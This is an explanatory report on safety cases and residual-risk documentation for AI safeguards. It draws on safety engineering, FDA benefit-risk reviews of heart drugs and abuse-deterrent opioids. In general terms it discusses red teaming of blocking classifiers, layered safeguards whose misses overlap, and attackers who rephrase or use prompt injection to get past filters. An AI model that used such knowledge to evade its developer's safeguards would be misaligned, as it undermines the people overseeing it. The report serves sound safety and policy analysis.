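# Safety Cases and Residual-Risk Documentation for AI Safeguards

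## What a safety case is and what residual risk means

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment, and a regulator or independent assessor examines them. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the idea. Much of what they must show concerns safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier that blocks them, or banning accounts. No safeguard prevents all harm, so some risk remains after a developer has applied them. This is called residual risk, and a safety case for these models is largely an argument that the residual risk is small enough to accept.

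### Hazard, risk and what remains

Suppose a developer offers an AI assistant to anyone through a website, and the underlying model knows enough science to help with a dangerous task. The developer therefore adds a blocking classifier, a second, smaller model that scores each request and reply for danger and stops the exchange when the score passes a set level.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies standard terms from safety engineering to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the model's ability to give expert help with the task. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as a person with bad intentions getting that help. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. AI researchers more often speak of a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. For the assistant,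 it might describe a science graduate working alone, with a few months to spare and an ordinary account. Feakins and colleagues regard the threat model as the counterpart of the hazardous event. The match is imperfect because this threat model includes a person who wants the harm to happen, whereas a hazardous event in a chemical plant may require only a worn seal.

Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce the risk only where they can't eliminate it. The hazard is difficult to eliminate from the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that training data on pathogens could help an attacker but also helps people who develop vaccines. So the developer keeps the knowledge in the model and adds the classifier, which makes harm less likely but no less severe.

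Someone then has to accept the residual risk. In British practice this is the "risk owner" or duty holder, and the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers all to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. AI developers themselves set most of the capability levels at which they add safeguards, under voluntary commitments.

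### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several of the AI papers borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's standard defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The argument must be comprehensible and convincing. The ministry's guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case from the report that summarises it at a given stage. The guidance accepts factual, historical and analytical evidence, as well as test results and judgement.

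*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the definition of a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example a risk below some threshold. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds, including who has access and which safeguards are running. On this view, a developer writing a safety case has to explain convincingly why its tests and practices imply an acceptable outcome, not just list the tests or show that it followed good practice. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has done so.

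Authors usually draw the argument as a tree. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A broad claim sits at the top, arguments break it into narrower claims, and the process goes on until each claim is specific enough for evidence to bear on it directly. A much shortened tree for the assistant could look like this:

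```
CLAIM 0  Open to the public with its classifier on, the assistant poses no
         unacceptable risk of helping someone carry out the dangerous task.
   ARGUMENT (decomposition): split the claim by route to the help
   SIDE-CLAIM: no other route matters

   CLAIM 1  People who ask through the ordinary interface rarely get the help.
      ARGUMENT (substitution): test attackers stand in for real attackers
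      SIDE-CLAIM: test attackers match real ones in skill and persistence
      EVIDENCE: results of a red team (people paid or invited to try to
                defeat the classifier)

   CLAIM 2  Outsiders cannot copy the model and run it without the classifier.
      EVIDENCE: security audit

   CLAIM 3  If the classifier weakens, the developer notices and repairs it in time.
      EVIDENCE: monitoring records; results of a repair drill
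```

The tree uses two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and is only as strong as the side-claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a similar one that can be tested, and it needs a side-claim that the two are similar enough. This tree depends most on the side-claim under Claim 1. If real attackers are more persistent than the red team, Claim 1 can be false even when the red team's results are accurate. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of challenge a defeater, and recommend including defeaters in the tree.

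In claims 2 and 3, evidence sits directly under the claim with no argument for why it is sufficient, a fault that Feakins and colleagues also find in the Goemans template. For example, an audit might have looked at the wrong doors. Goal Structuring Notation, the main rival notation, has more building blocks (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications), which give the author more places to explain why the evidence is sufficient but make the diagram busier.

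A complete case would also include trees for other risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control over the model. Goemans and colleagues note that risks which are acceptable individually may not be acceptable in total. The case therefore needs a separate claim about the overall residual risk, which is all the remaining risks taken together.

### From Windscale to language models

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the safety case to the regulations that followed a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of a safety case to 1965, the year Parliament consolidated the early statutes in the *Nuclear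 Installations Act 1965*.

Other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries. They link the petrochemical rules to the 1976 chemical plant accident in Seveso, Italy, and the offshore rules to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement in 1996.

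Before these reforms, prescriptive rules required an operator to show that it had met technical requirements the regulator had written. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to demonstrate that it has met that goal, by whatever means suit its system. This leaves room for new technology, which is a large part of the appeal for AI, because nobody yet knows which technical requirements to write.

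A safety case can also rest on bad arguments. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and critics complain that they give false assurance. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the British judge Haddon-Cave (2017) endorses the advice to argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe.

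In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, counted at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025. Buhl and colleagues see the safety case as a companion document to the framework, covering a single system. The developer can use the safety case to show that it followed its framework, but must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release.

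Feakins and colleagues think that something was lost when safety cases were adapted for AI. An aircraft engine is safe because of a long series of design decisions, and testing is one check among many. In most of the AI work, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because no problem was found. Under the defence guidance, the case begins while a project is still a concept. The criticism is a fair description of the AI work, although Buhl and colleagues deliberately chose deployment as their main example, and Goemans and colleagues say outright that a full case for a frontier model does not yet seem feasible. The criticism matters a good deal for a blocking classifier, because the strength of an argument from not having found a hole depends on how much effort went into looking.

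### Lacking an ability, or containing it

The developer of the assistant could try to avoid the classifier question by arguing that the model cannot give useful help with the dangerous task even with every safeguard switched off, so no safeguard has to work. This is called an inability argument, and Goemans and colleagues develop one for cyberattacks. The developer first lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a means of harm and a target. It starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with hard ones. It then turns each risk model into proxy tasks, such as contests to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system, and measures how the model does on them, alone or with people using it. The argument holds if the model does not raise an attacker to the next tier of skill, for instance from technical novice to cybersecurity apprentice.

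Once a model passes that point, the developer has to concede that the model has the dangerous ability and argue that the safeguards contain it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this a "red teamed" safety case, since most of the evidence comes from attempts to break through the safeguards. The paper acknowledges that red teaming can quantify how difficult it is to reach the dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to estimate overall risk from that difficulty.

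Developers have already had to switch from arguing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm to arguing that its safeguards prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Evidence that a model is too weak holds until someone trains it further or gives it better tools, but a classifier that worked one month can fail the next with no change to the model, because someone has found a way past it and told others.

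### The residual-risk sum

The simplest bridge from test results to risk is a multiplication:

```
residual risk = initial risk × share of harmful attempts not stopped
```

Suppose, hypothetically, that people try to use the assistant for harm 1,000 times a year, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm if nothing stops it. The initial risk is then about 1 in 100 per year. (Strictly, it should count only uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from access to the assistant.) A classifier that stops 90% of the attempts leaves a residual risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "threshold-based argument" for a case in which the developer estimates the residual risk and shows that it lies within tolerable bounds.

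Developers usually layer several safeguards, a strategy known as defence in depth, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the developer also trains the model to refuse, and this second layer stops 90% of harmful attempts too. If the two layers fail independently, the share that gets past both is the product of their miss rates, which is 10% of 10%, or 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule for any number of layers. If the same attempts get past both layers, the share is still 10%, and the second layer stops no additional attempts. In general, the developer has to multiply the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate *among the attempts that the first one missed*. Testing the second layer on its own does not measure that second rate.

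Between the two extremes the answer depends on how strongly the misses correlate. For two layers that each miss 10%, the share that passes both is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation coefficient:

| Correlation between the two layers' misses | Share of attempts that passes both | Residual risk per year in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.30 | 3.7% | about 1 in 2,700 |
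| 0.75 | 7.75% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 (the same attempts) | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The middle rows have some empirical support. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of seven safeguards around one model. Their misses correlated positively in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of the correlation vanished when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, so it probably arose because some attacks are hard for every layer to catch. Knowing this does not help the developer, because the same number of attacks gets through whatever the cause of the correlation.

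More testing cannot always show how much the safeguards' misses overlap. The overlap is hardest to measure for the safeguards that a developer would most like to rely on, because they miss so few attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard blocked 96% of the attacks, which left too few misses to compare with those of the other layers.

The independence assumption matters more with every added layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. With complete overlap, the figure would be one in ten. Safety cases may well need very small probabilities. In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable.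 If the harm in the example were that large, the safeguards could let through no more than one attempt in 100,000. Five independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would achieve this in theory, but fully overlapping layers would still let through one attempt in ten, however many there were.

Goemans and colleagues do not use a numerical threshold, because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. They use "no unacceptable risk" instead, admit that the phrase leaves much to interpretation, and leave others to decide how much risk a system's benefits would justify. They are probably right about the final figure, but the sum is still useful because a developer who writes it down has to state their assumptions about overlap.

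It also has to treat the share stopped as a fixed number, but that share can change when a safeguard is meant to stop people. A pressure valve that sticks once in a thousand uses will keep sticking at about that rate until it wears, whereas someone blocked by a classifier can rephrase and try again. Bengio and colleagues report that in developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which attackers craft inputs to get round a model's safeguards, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that stops 93% of attempts could still be defeated by half of the attackers who try ten times. Attackers also learn from their failures and from each other. Shah and colleagues respond by giving the red team advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker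 may put in far more effort. How large an advantage is enough remains a guess, because nobody has observed those attackers.

The other difficulty is that test results can go out of date. A test measures the classifier's efficacy, which is how well it works under test conditions. The residual risk depends on its effectiveness, which is how well it works in actual use, with the users, tools and model version in place at the time. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring and a written procedure for revising the case when the threats change. Both remedies assume that the developer can still change or withdraw the system, but a developer that has published the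 model for anyone to download cannot take the copies back.

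## How the US drug regulator writes down benefit, risk and uncertainty

Goemans and colleagues left it to others to decide how much risk an AI system's benefits would justify. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar decision for every new medicine sold in the United States, and its reviewers record it in a standard table, the Benefit-Risk Framework. By law, the FDA can approve a drug only if it is safe and effective for the use on its label. Since every drug can cause harm, the agency considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. The finished table is a benefit-risk statement, a written judgement that a product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, with the evidence and uncertainties behind it.

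### Four rows and two columns

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), its guidance for drug companies, describes a framework with four rows. The first row, on the condition, covers who has the disease, how it progresses and how it affects people's lives. The second, on current treatment options, covers how well they work and which patients they fail. These two rows come first because they determine how much risk and uncertainty the FDA will tolerate. It may accept a good deal of both for a serious disease with no good treatment. It accepts less when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the drug as a preventive.

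In the benefit row, reviewers consider how large the effect was, how long it lasts and whether the trial measured something that matters to patients. They also ask whether the result would hold for people unlike those in the trial, such as older patients with several illnesses. In the last row, on risk and risk management, they consider the severity, likelihood and reversibility of each harm, how certain it is that the drug caused it, the potential for misuse, and how well the proposed precautions are likely to work.

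Each row has two columns. The reviewer records what the studies found and what they left unknown under "evidence and uncertainties", then states what follows from this and why under "conclusions and reasons". The second column corresponds to the argument in a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues found missing from parts of the Goemans template. Below the rows, the reviewer writes an overall conclusion that weighs the benefits against the risks, given the disease and the available treatments.

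Any row can include uncertainties. A trial may be too small to give a precise estimate, or its patients may have had closer supervision than ordinary patients get. The FDA also counts a precaution as a source of uncertainty if nobody has studied it in a trial or if it would be difficult to carry out. An AI developer who followed this rule would have to list an untested safeguard as an uncertainty and could not simply count it as reducing the risk.

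The table makes the FDA's reasoning easier to inspect, but the framework contains no formula for the decision. The FDA describes the assessment as inevitably a qualitative and subjective judgement. Companies may submit numerical models that weigh benefits against risks, and these can inform the decision but do not determine it. When Congress required the FDA to adopt a structured framework, it also specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval.

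US regulations require a company's drug application to include a summary of benefits and risks that explains why the benefits exceed the risks under the conditions stated on the label. The summary goes in section 2.5.6 of the Common Technical Document, the international format for drug applications, which is covered by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) guideline M4E(R2). The FDA recommends that companies report effects in both absolute and relative terms, with confidence intervals, and point out where ordinary use is likely to differ from the trial. FDA reviewers then make their own assessment from the submitted evidence.

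### A heart drug that can cause heart failure

In December 2025 FDA reviewers finished assessing aficamten, which Cytokinetics sells as MyQorzo. The drug treats obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease in which thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow out of the heart. Aficamten makes the muscle contract less forcefully. If it weakens the contractions too much, the heart can't pump enough blood, which is a form of heart failure. Doctors watch for this by using ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out.

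*Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Review(s)*, by two of the reviewers, Booze and Beasley (2025), discusses the disease, the existing treatments, the benefit and the risk in prose, in the same order as the framework. The table below rearranges their findings into the framework's rows and columns. The number of patients comes from the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Myqorzo*, and the harm rates come from Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approved NDA for Aficamten to Treat Patients With Obstructive Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*.

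| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | About 1 in 3,000 US adults has symptoms of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and about 70% of all cases are obstructive. Many people have no symptoms and never get a diagnosis. | The disease is chronic and progressive. It raises the risk of stroke, heart failure and death. |
| Current treatments | Doctors start with beta blockers or calcium channel blockers, but low blood pressure or a slow heartbeat can limit the dose. If symptoms persist, they can turn to mavacamten (a similar drug), disopyramide, or a procedure to reduce the thickened muscle. | Patients with persistent symptoms have options, each with its own risks, and should discuss them with their doctor. |
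| Benefit | 282 patients took part in a placebo-controlled trial. The main measure was the change in peak oxygen uptake during exercise after 24 weeks. | Patients on the drug had a statistically and clinically significant improvement. Secondary measures also improved. |
| Risk and risk management | Ejection fraction fell below 50% in 3.5% of patients on the drug and 0.7% on placebo. No patient had worsening heart failure. The risk seems to persist in the long term, and may be greater in patients whom the trial excluded. | The drug can cause heart failure. Regular ultrasound scans can detect it, but doctors and patients may let the scans lapse. |

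The harm rates rest on very few events. If the two groups were about equal in size, the ejection fraction fell below 50% in about five patients on the drug and one on placebo. The absence of worsening heart failure is only weakly reassuring, because with no events among about 140 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of patients). Patients will also take aficamten indefinitely, far longer than 24 weeks.

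Serious adverse events of all kinds were less common on aficamten (5.6%) than on placebo (9.3%), so overall counts would have hidden the specific harm that the reviewers concentrated on. They had reason to expect that harm from the way the drug works.

The 3.5% also comes from a trial in which doctors adjusted each patient's dose at weeks 2, 4 and 6 based on heart scans. It is therefore a residual risk, measured with the precaution in place, and we cannot infer from it what would happen to patients who took the drug without scans.

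Published figures for mavacamten (brand name Camzyos), which the FDA approved in 2022, allow a direct comparison of benefit and harm. The subgroup counts in the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Camzyos* add up to 45 of 123 patients (37%) improving on the drug and 22 of 128 (17%) on placebo. About one patient in five therefore improved because of the drug. The drug-safety publication Worst Pills, Best Pills reports the FDA's estimate that for every 140 patients treated, 28 improve and one has a serious adverse event. It also criticises the trial as small and short, which is a reason to treat the adverse-event figure as less certain than the benefit figure.

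The FDA accepted aficamten's remaining risk on the condition that the drug has a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the FDA can require when a label alone would not control a serious risk. Booze and Beasley report that their division and the cardiology division both consider a REMS necessary "to ensure the benefits outweigh the risk" of heart failure. The favourable judgement thus applies to aficamten with the programme in place, just as a safety case for an AI model applies only while certain safeguards are running.

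### What the FDA requires after approval

The label is the most basic control. Aficamten's has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about heart failure. Epocrates' *FDA greenlights aficamten for symptomatic obstructive hypertrophic* summarises the label's instructions. Doctors should not start the drug in patients whose ejection fraction is below 55%, should reduce the dose if ejection fraction falls below 50%, and should interrupt treatment if it falls below 40% or the patient develops symptoms of heart failure.

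Cytokinetics first applied without a REMS and proposed other ways of managing the risk, but the reviewers disagreed. They expected prescribers to be specialists who knew about the danger, and worried more about whether the scans would happen. A patient on a steady dose needs fewer scans and may see them as less important. The symptoms of heart failure give little warning because they overlap with those of the disease being treated. In March 2025 the FDA told the company it would need a REMS, and the company submitted one 24 days later.

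Under the programme, only certified doctors can prescribe aficamten and only certified pharmacies can dispense it. The doctor submits a form documenting that the patient has had a recent scan, and the pharmacy needs an authorisation based on that form before it can dispense the drug. Once the dose is steady, scans are due every three months if the ejection fraction is between 50% and 55%, and every six months if it is higher. The programme thus recreates the trial's monitoring in ordinary practice. The company must assess how well the programme works after 12 months and then every year.

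These programmes change with experience. In a letter about mavacamten, the FDA acknowledges a REMS assessment dated August 2022, less than four months after the drug's approval. In the same letter, it approves changes to the programme and adds results from another study to the label. In a later letter, it approves further changes that the company had applied for in October 2023.

The FDA can also order new studies when it approves a drug but still has questions about a known risk. One example is lecanemab (Leqembi), an Alzheimer's drug. In the main 18-month trial of 1,795 people, patients on the drug worsened 27% less on a dementia scale, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Approves Eisai Lecanemab Treatment Alzheimer Disease*. The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In slides for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that these usually cause no symptoms but can be life-threatening.

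The FDA's *Approval Package* (2023) for lecanemab includes no Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), but it requires three studies. The company must follow patients through a registry and report twice a year, with a final report due in January 2036. It must also compare treated and untreated patients in insurance or health records, and provide trial data on people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk. The FDA explained that waiting for doctors and patients to report problems would not be enough to assess these risks. The approval letter therefore lists the open questions with a date for answering each one, and a safety case for an AI model could do the same.

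Companies do not always complete the studies they promise a regulator, even when there is a deadline. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a follow-up of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. If a safety case relies on evidence that the developer will collect after release, a reader needs to know what happens if that evidence never arrives.

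### Filling in the table for an AI model

The row for the condition is already hard to fill in for the previous section's AI assistant with a blocking classifier. Aficamten has one approved use, in adults with symptoms of a particular disease, but people use the assistant to write letters, fix software and revise for exams, and they will find new uses next month. The developer can describe the misuse it worries about in a threat model, but that leaves out the beneficial uses.

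The row for current treatments transfers more easily. It would describe what people could do without the assistant. A student might use a search engine or a rival product, while an attacker would have textbooks. The developer needs to consider the attacker's alternatives to estimate uplift, since help that an attacker could easily find elsewhere adds little risk.

AI developers have the least evidence for the benefit row. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that policymakers have concentrated on the risks of AI and done too little to check whether the systems work. It points out that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific, testable claims. It wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and what benefits it offers, since nobody can judge whether benefits outweigh harms without evidence of both. It does not consider profit and growth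 sufficient evidence. This is a fair criticism of any developer that cites large benefits to justify releasing a risky model but has measured only the risks.

The risk row can include the assistant's classifier and the results of red teaming. The classifier resembles a drug more closely than the model does, because it has a single purpose and can be compared with an obvious alternative, the same model with the classifier switched off. A developer could randomly assign testers to one version or the other and count how many got dangerous help. But the developer can't recruit real attackers into the trial, and real attackers adapt to get around safeguards. An ultrasound scan of the heart doesn't face this problem. The FDA has dealt with people trying to defeat a safeguard mainly when regulating opioids.

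The people who benefit from an AI model are often not the people it harms. Someone who takes aficamten gets the better exercise capacity and also bears the risk of heart failure. They can discuss the trade-off with a doctor and stop if the drug doesn't help, so the FDA pays attention to whether a label gives patients enough information to decide for themselves. But if an attacker used the assistant to cause an outbreak, most of the victims would have had no say, and many would never have used it, so a warning to users would not protect them.

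The FDA's estimate for mavacamten, 28 patients helped for one seriously harmed, is easy to interpret because all 29 come from one group of 140 people with the same disease. A similar estimate for the assistant would compare small conveniences for millions of users with a small chance of many deaths among strangers. Dividing that chance by the number of users would make it look negligible, although the total harm would be the same. Someone would also have to judge how much danger to strangers the users' convenience justifies, which a clinical trial cannot determine.

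Drug regulation offers partial precedents. The FDA considers transmission to other people when it reviews vaccines and treatments for communicable diseases. For controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among anyone who may get hold of the drug. It also judges a drug by its effect on the whole intended population, and may refuse approval even when some patients would accept the risk. An AI regulator could extend this reasoning to people who never use the product. But in these precedents the main beneficiaries are a known group with a medical need, whereas the assistant's developer would have to add up benefits across nearly everyone.

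Even without misuse by attackers, the people who benefit from an AI system may not be the people it harms. The AI Now Institute observes that employers, police forces, banks and healthcare providers often use AI on people with less power than themselves. Those people may not know about it, and may have no means of redress if it harms them. A benefit-risk statement for such a system would need separate entries for the organisation that uses it and the people subject to it, because a combined total could show a net benefit even if one side bore all the harm.

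### Whether AI needs its own FDA

Several researchers and companies have proposed that governments license advanced AI models roughly as the FDA licenses drugs. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple application of this kind of regulation, which they call approval regulation, would suit frontier AI poorly. Under approval regulation, the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage, such as selling it. The testing requirement is effective because the regulator can refuse approval. The regulator demands more evidence than companies would need to satisfy themselves, so they test more. They also have reason to behave well, since they will need approval for future products. Cytokinetics' quick submission of a REMS is a small example of the effect this power can have.

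Approval regulation requires a clearly defined product, such as a molecule. Anyone who trains an AI model further or embeds it in new software can change its risks, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs a new approval. It would also have trouble pooling evidence, because thousands of patients take the same molecule, but incidents involving differently modified models may have little in common. A model can also be dangerous before release. A drug that never reaches the market usually goes unused, whereas thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. A regulator might therefore have to control training as well as sale.

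The regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists, so they are difficult to run in secret. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers in 2024, and they note that US government agencies, by contrast, employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Small or foreign developers could be especially hard to monitor. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice it, though this would help less if training came to need less computing power.

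Carpenter and Ezell's most important objection is that it may be impossible to assign probabilities to the harms from AI, or even to list them all. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways of estimating how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators use on financial institutions, which examine only the scenarios that someone has imagined. The tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

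Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation, but say they have not shown it to be impossible. The second obstacle looks harder to remove. A law could give inspectors access to laboratories, but nobody can collect a large sample of catastrophes. If about 140 patients are too few to rule out a harm that affects one in 100, then no feasible number of observed deployments could confirm that a risk is below the yearly limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration. A case for such a low risk has to rely on an argument about how the harm would happen and what would prevent it.

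In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball accepts that advanced AI needs some regulation but rejects an FDA-style regime because of its scope. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. He doubts that one licensing body could deal with every risk from a general-purpose technology, and thinks it would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He would rather have developers disclose the most serious risks, government agencies test for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations check developers' claims about their safeguards.

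One reply is to write a separate statement for each serious risk, as the FDA does for each use of a drug. This would make the documents manageable, but the developer would still make a single decision to release the model for all its uses. A private auditor could confirm that a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous requests, as claimed, and still have no authority to decide whether the remaining 10% is acceptable. Somebody would still have to make that judgment, as the FDA does in the last part of its table.

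The AI Now Institute focuses more on what AI regulators could borrow from the FDA than on whether they should copy the whole system. It emphasises documentation as well as evidence that products work. Drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal material, and the agency publishes much of it in another form with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Outsiders can therefore read that the company first proposed aficamten without a REMS and that the reviewers objected. Similar rules for AI would make external audits more useful and give investigators records to examine after an accident. The institute acknowledges that they would also make development slower and more expensive, and that the burden might differ between startups and large companies.

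It also points out that the FDA does not work alone. Doctors have a duty to their patients, insurers decide what to pay for, and whistleblowers report misconduct. The aficamten programme depends on this network because it needs prescribers who can lose their certification and pharmacies that can refuse to dispense the drug. AI has few equivalents. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, as a pharmacy can, but it also earns money from that customer. When a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can refuse customers in this way.

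Carpenter and Ezell expect some of these conditions to develop over time, as they did for drugs. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect most drugs and remove them, but only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Scientific advances and public crises drove these changes. Lighter AI rules, such as mandatory reporting, could produce similar lessons. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach is weak for the most severe risks, because the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

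## Abuse-deterrent opioids: a drug safeguard tested by people who try to defeat it

The heart scans that aficamten patients need may lapse through neglect, but nobody gains by defeating them. Some people who take opioid painkillers, however, want the effect that the manufacturer is trying to prevent. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its original OxyContin opioid tablets with a version that is physically harder to abuse, and the FDA had to decide what evidence would show that such a tablet works. AI developers face a similar problem with blocking classifiers, whose effect also depends on what determined users do after being blocked.

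The original OxyContin released the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, so one tablet could hold a large dose. The FDA approved it in 1995, expecting the slow release to discourage abuse because users would get no sudden high. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, shows that this expectation was badly wrong. The number of people who admitted taking OxyContin for non-medical purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003. Users could easily defeat the slow release, and federal auditors thought a safety warning on the label might have inadvertently alerted people to one way of doing so.

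Purdue first applied in November 2007 to sell a tougher tablet. The FDA rejected the application, chiefly because the studies behind the proposed label claims were poor. Purdue also planned to keep selling its strongest tablets in the old form under the same name. Wolfe (2020) quotes the agency's concern that prescribers would assume these tablets had the same protection as the new ones, in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, his testimony for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

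The FDA approved the new tablet in April 2010. It is harder to alter for snorting or injection, but people can still swallow too many whole tablets, as the FDA's advisers had pointed out before the approval. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, states that swallowing intact tablets or capsules is the most common form of opioid abuse. It adds that some abuse will probably always remain because the product must still deliver the opioid to the patient. An AI developer that keeps scientific knowledge in its model for legitimate users accepts a similar limit on its safeguards.

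### Four kinds of evidence

The FDA defines abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physiological effect. A product counts as abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully deters abuse, even if it doesn't fully prevent it. The FDA's guidance sets no minimum size for the deterrent effect. It divides the evidence into four categories, and companies gather the first three before the product goes on sale.

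In Category 1 studies, laboratory technicians try to defeat the tablet, using simple and sophisticated methods, and record how much effort this takes compared with an ordinary tablet. The company may also ask people who abuse opioids how they would go about it. These studies are the nearest equivalent to red teaming an AI model, and their results likewise cover only the methods that somebody tried. They measure how hard the tablet is to defeat but not how many people will make the effort. The FDA suggests that labels describe the studies only in general terms, so that they don't become a guide to defeating the product.

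Category 2 consists of pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how quickly. Speed matters because drugs that take effect quickly generally have more potential for abuse. Volunteers take the new tablet and a comparison product, each intact and altered. These studies show whether the barrier still works inside the body, but they can't show whether people will enjoy the effect or seek out the drug.

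In category 3, human abuse-potential studies, recreational opioid users take the altered new tablet, an ordinary opioid and a placebo on separate occasions, in random order and without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like the drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and the main analysis uses each person's highest rating. If C, T and P are the average highest ratings for the ordinary opioid, the new tablet and the placebo, the trial has to show that:

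```
C − P > 15               participants can tell the opioid from the placebo
C − T > δ × (C − 50)     the new tablet removes more than a share δ of the liking
```

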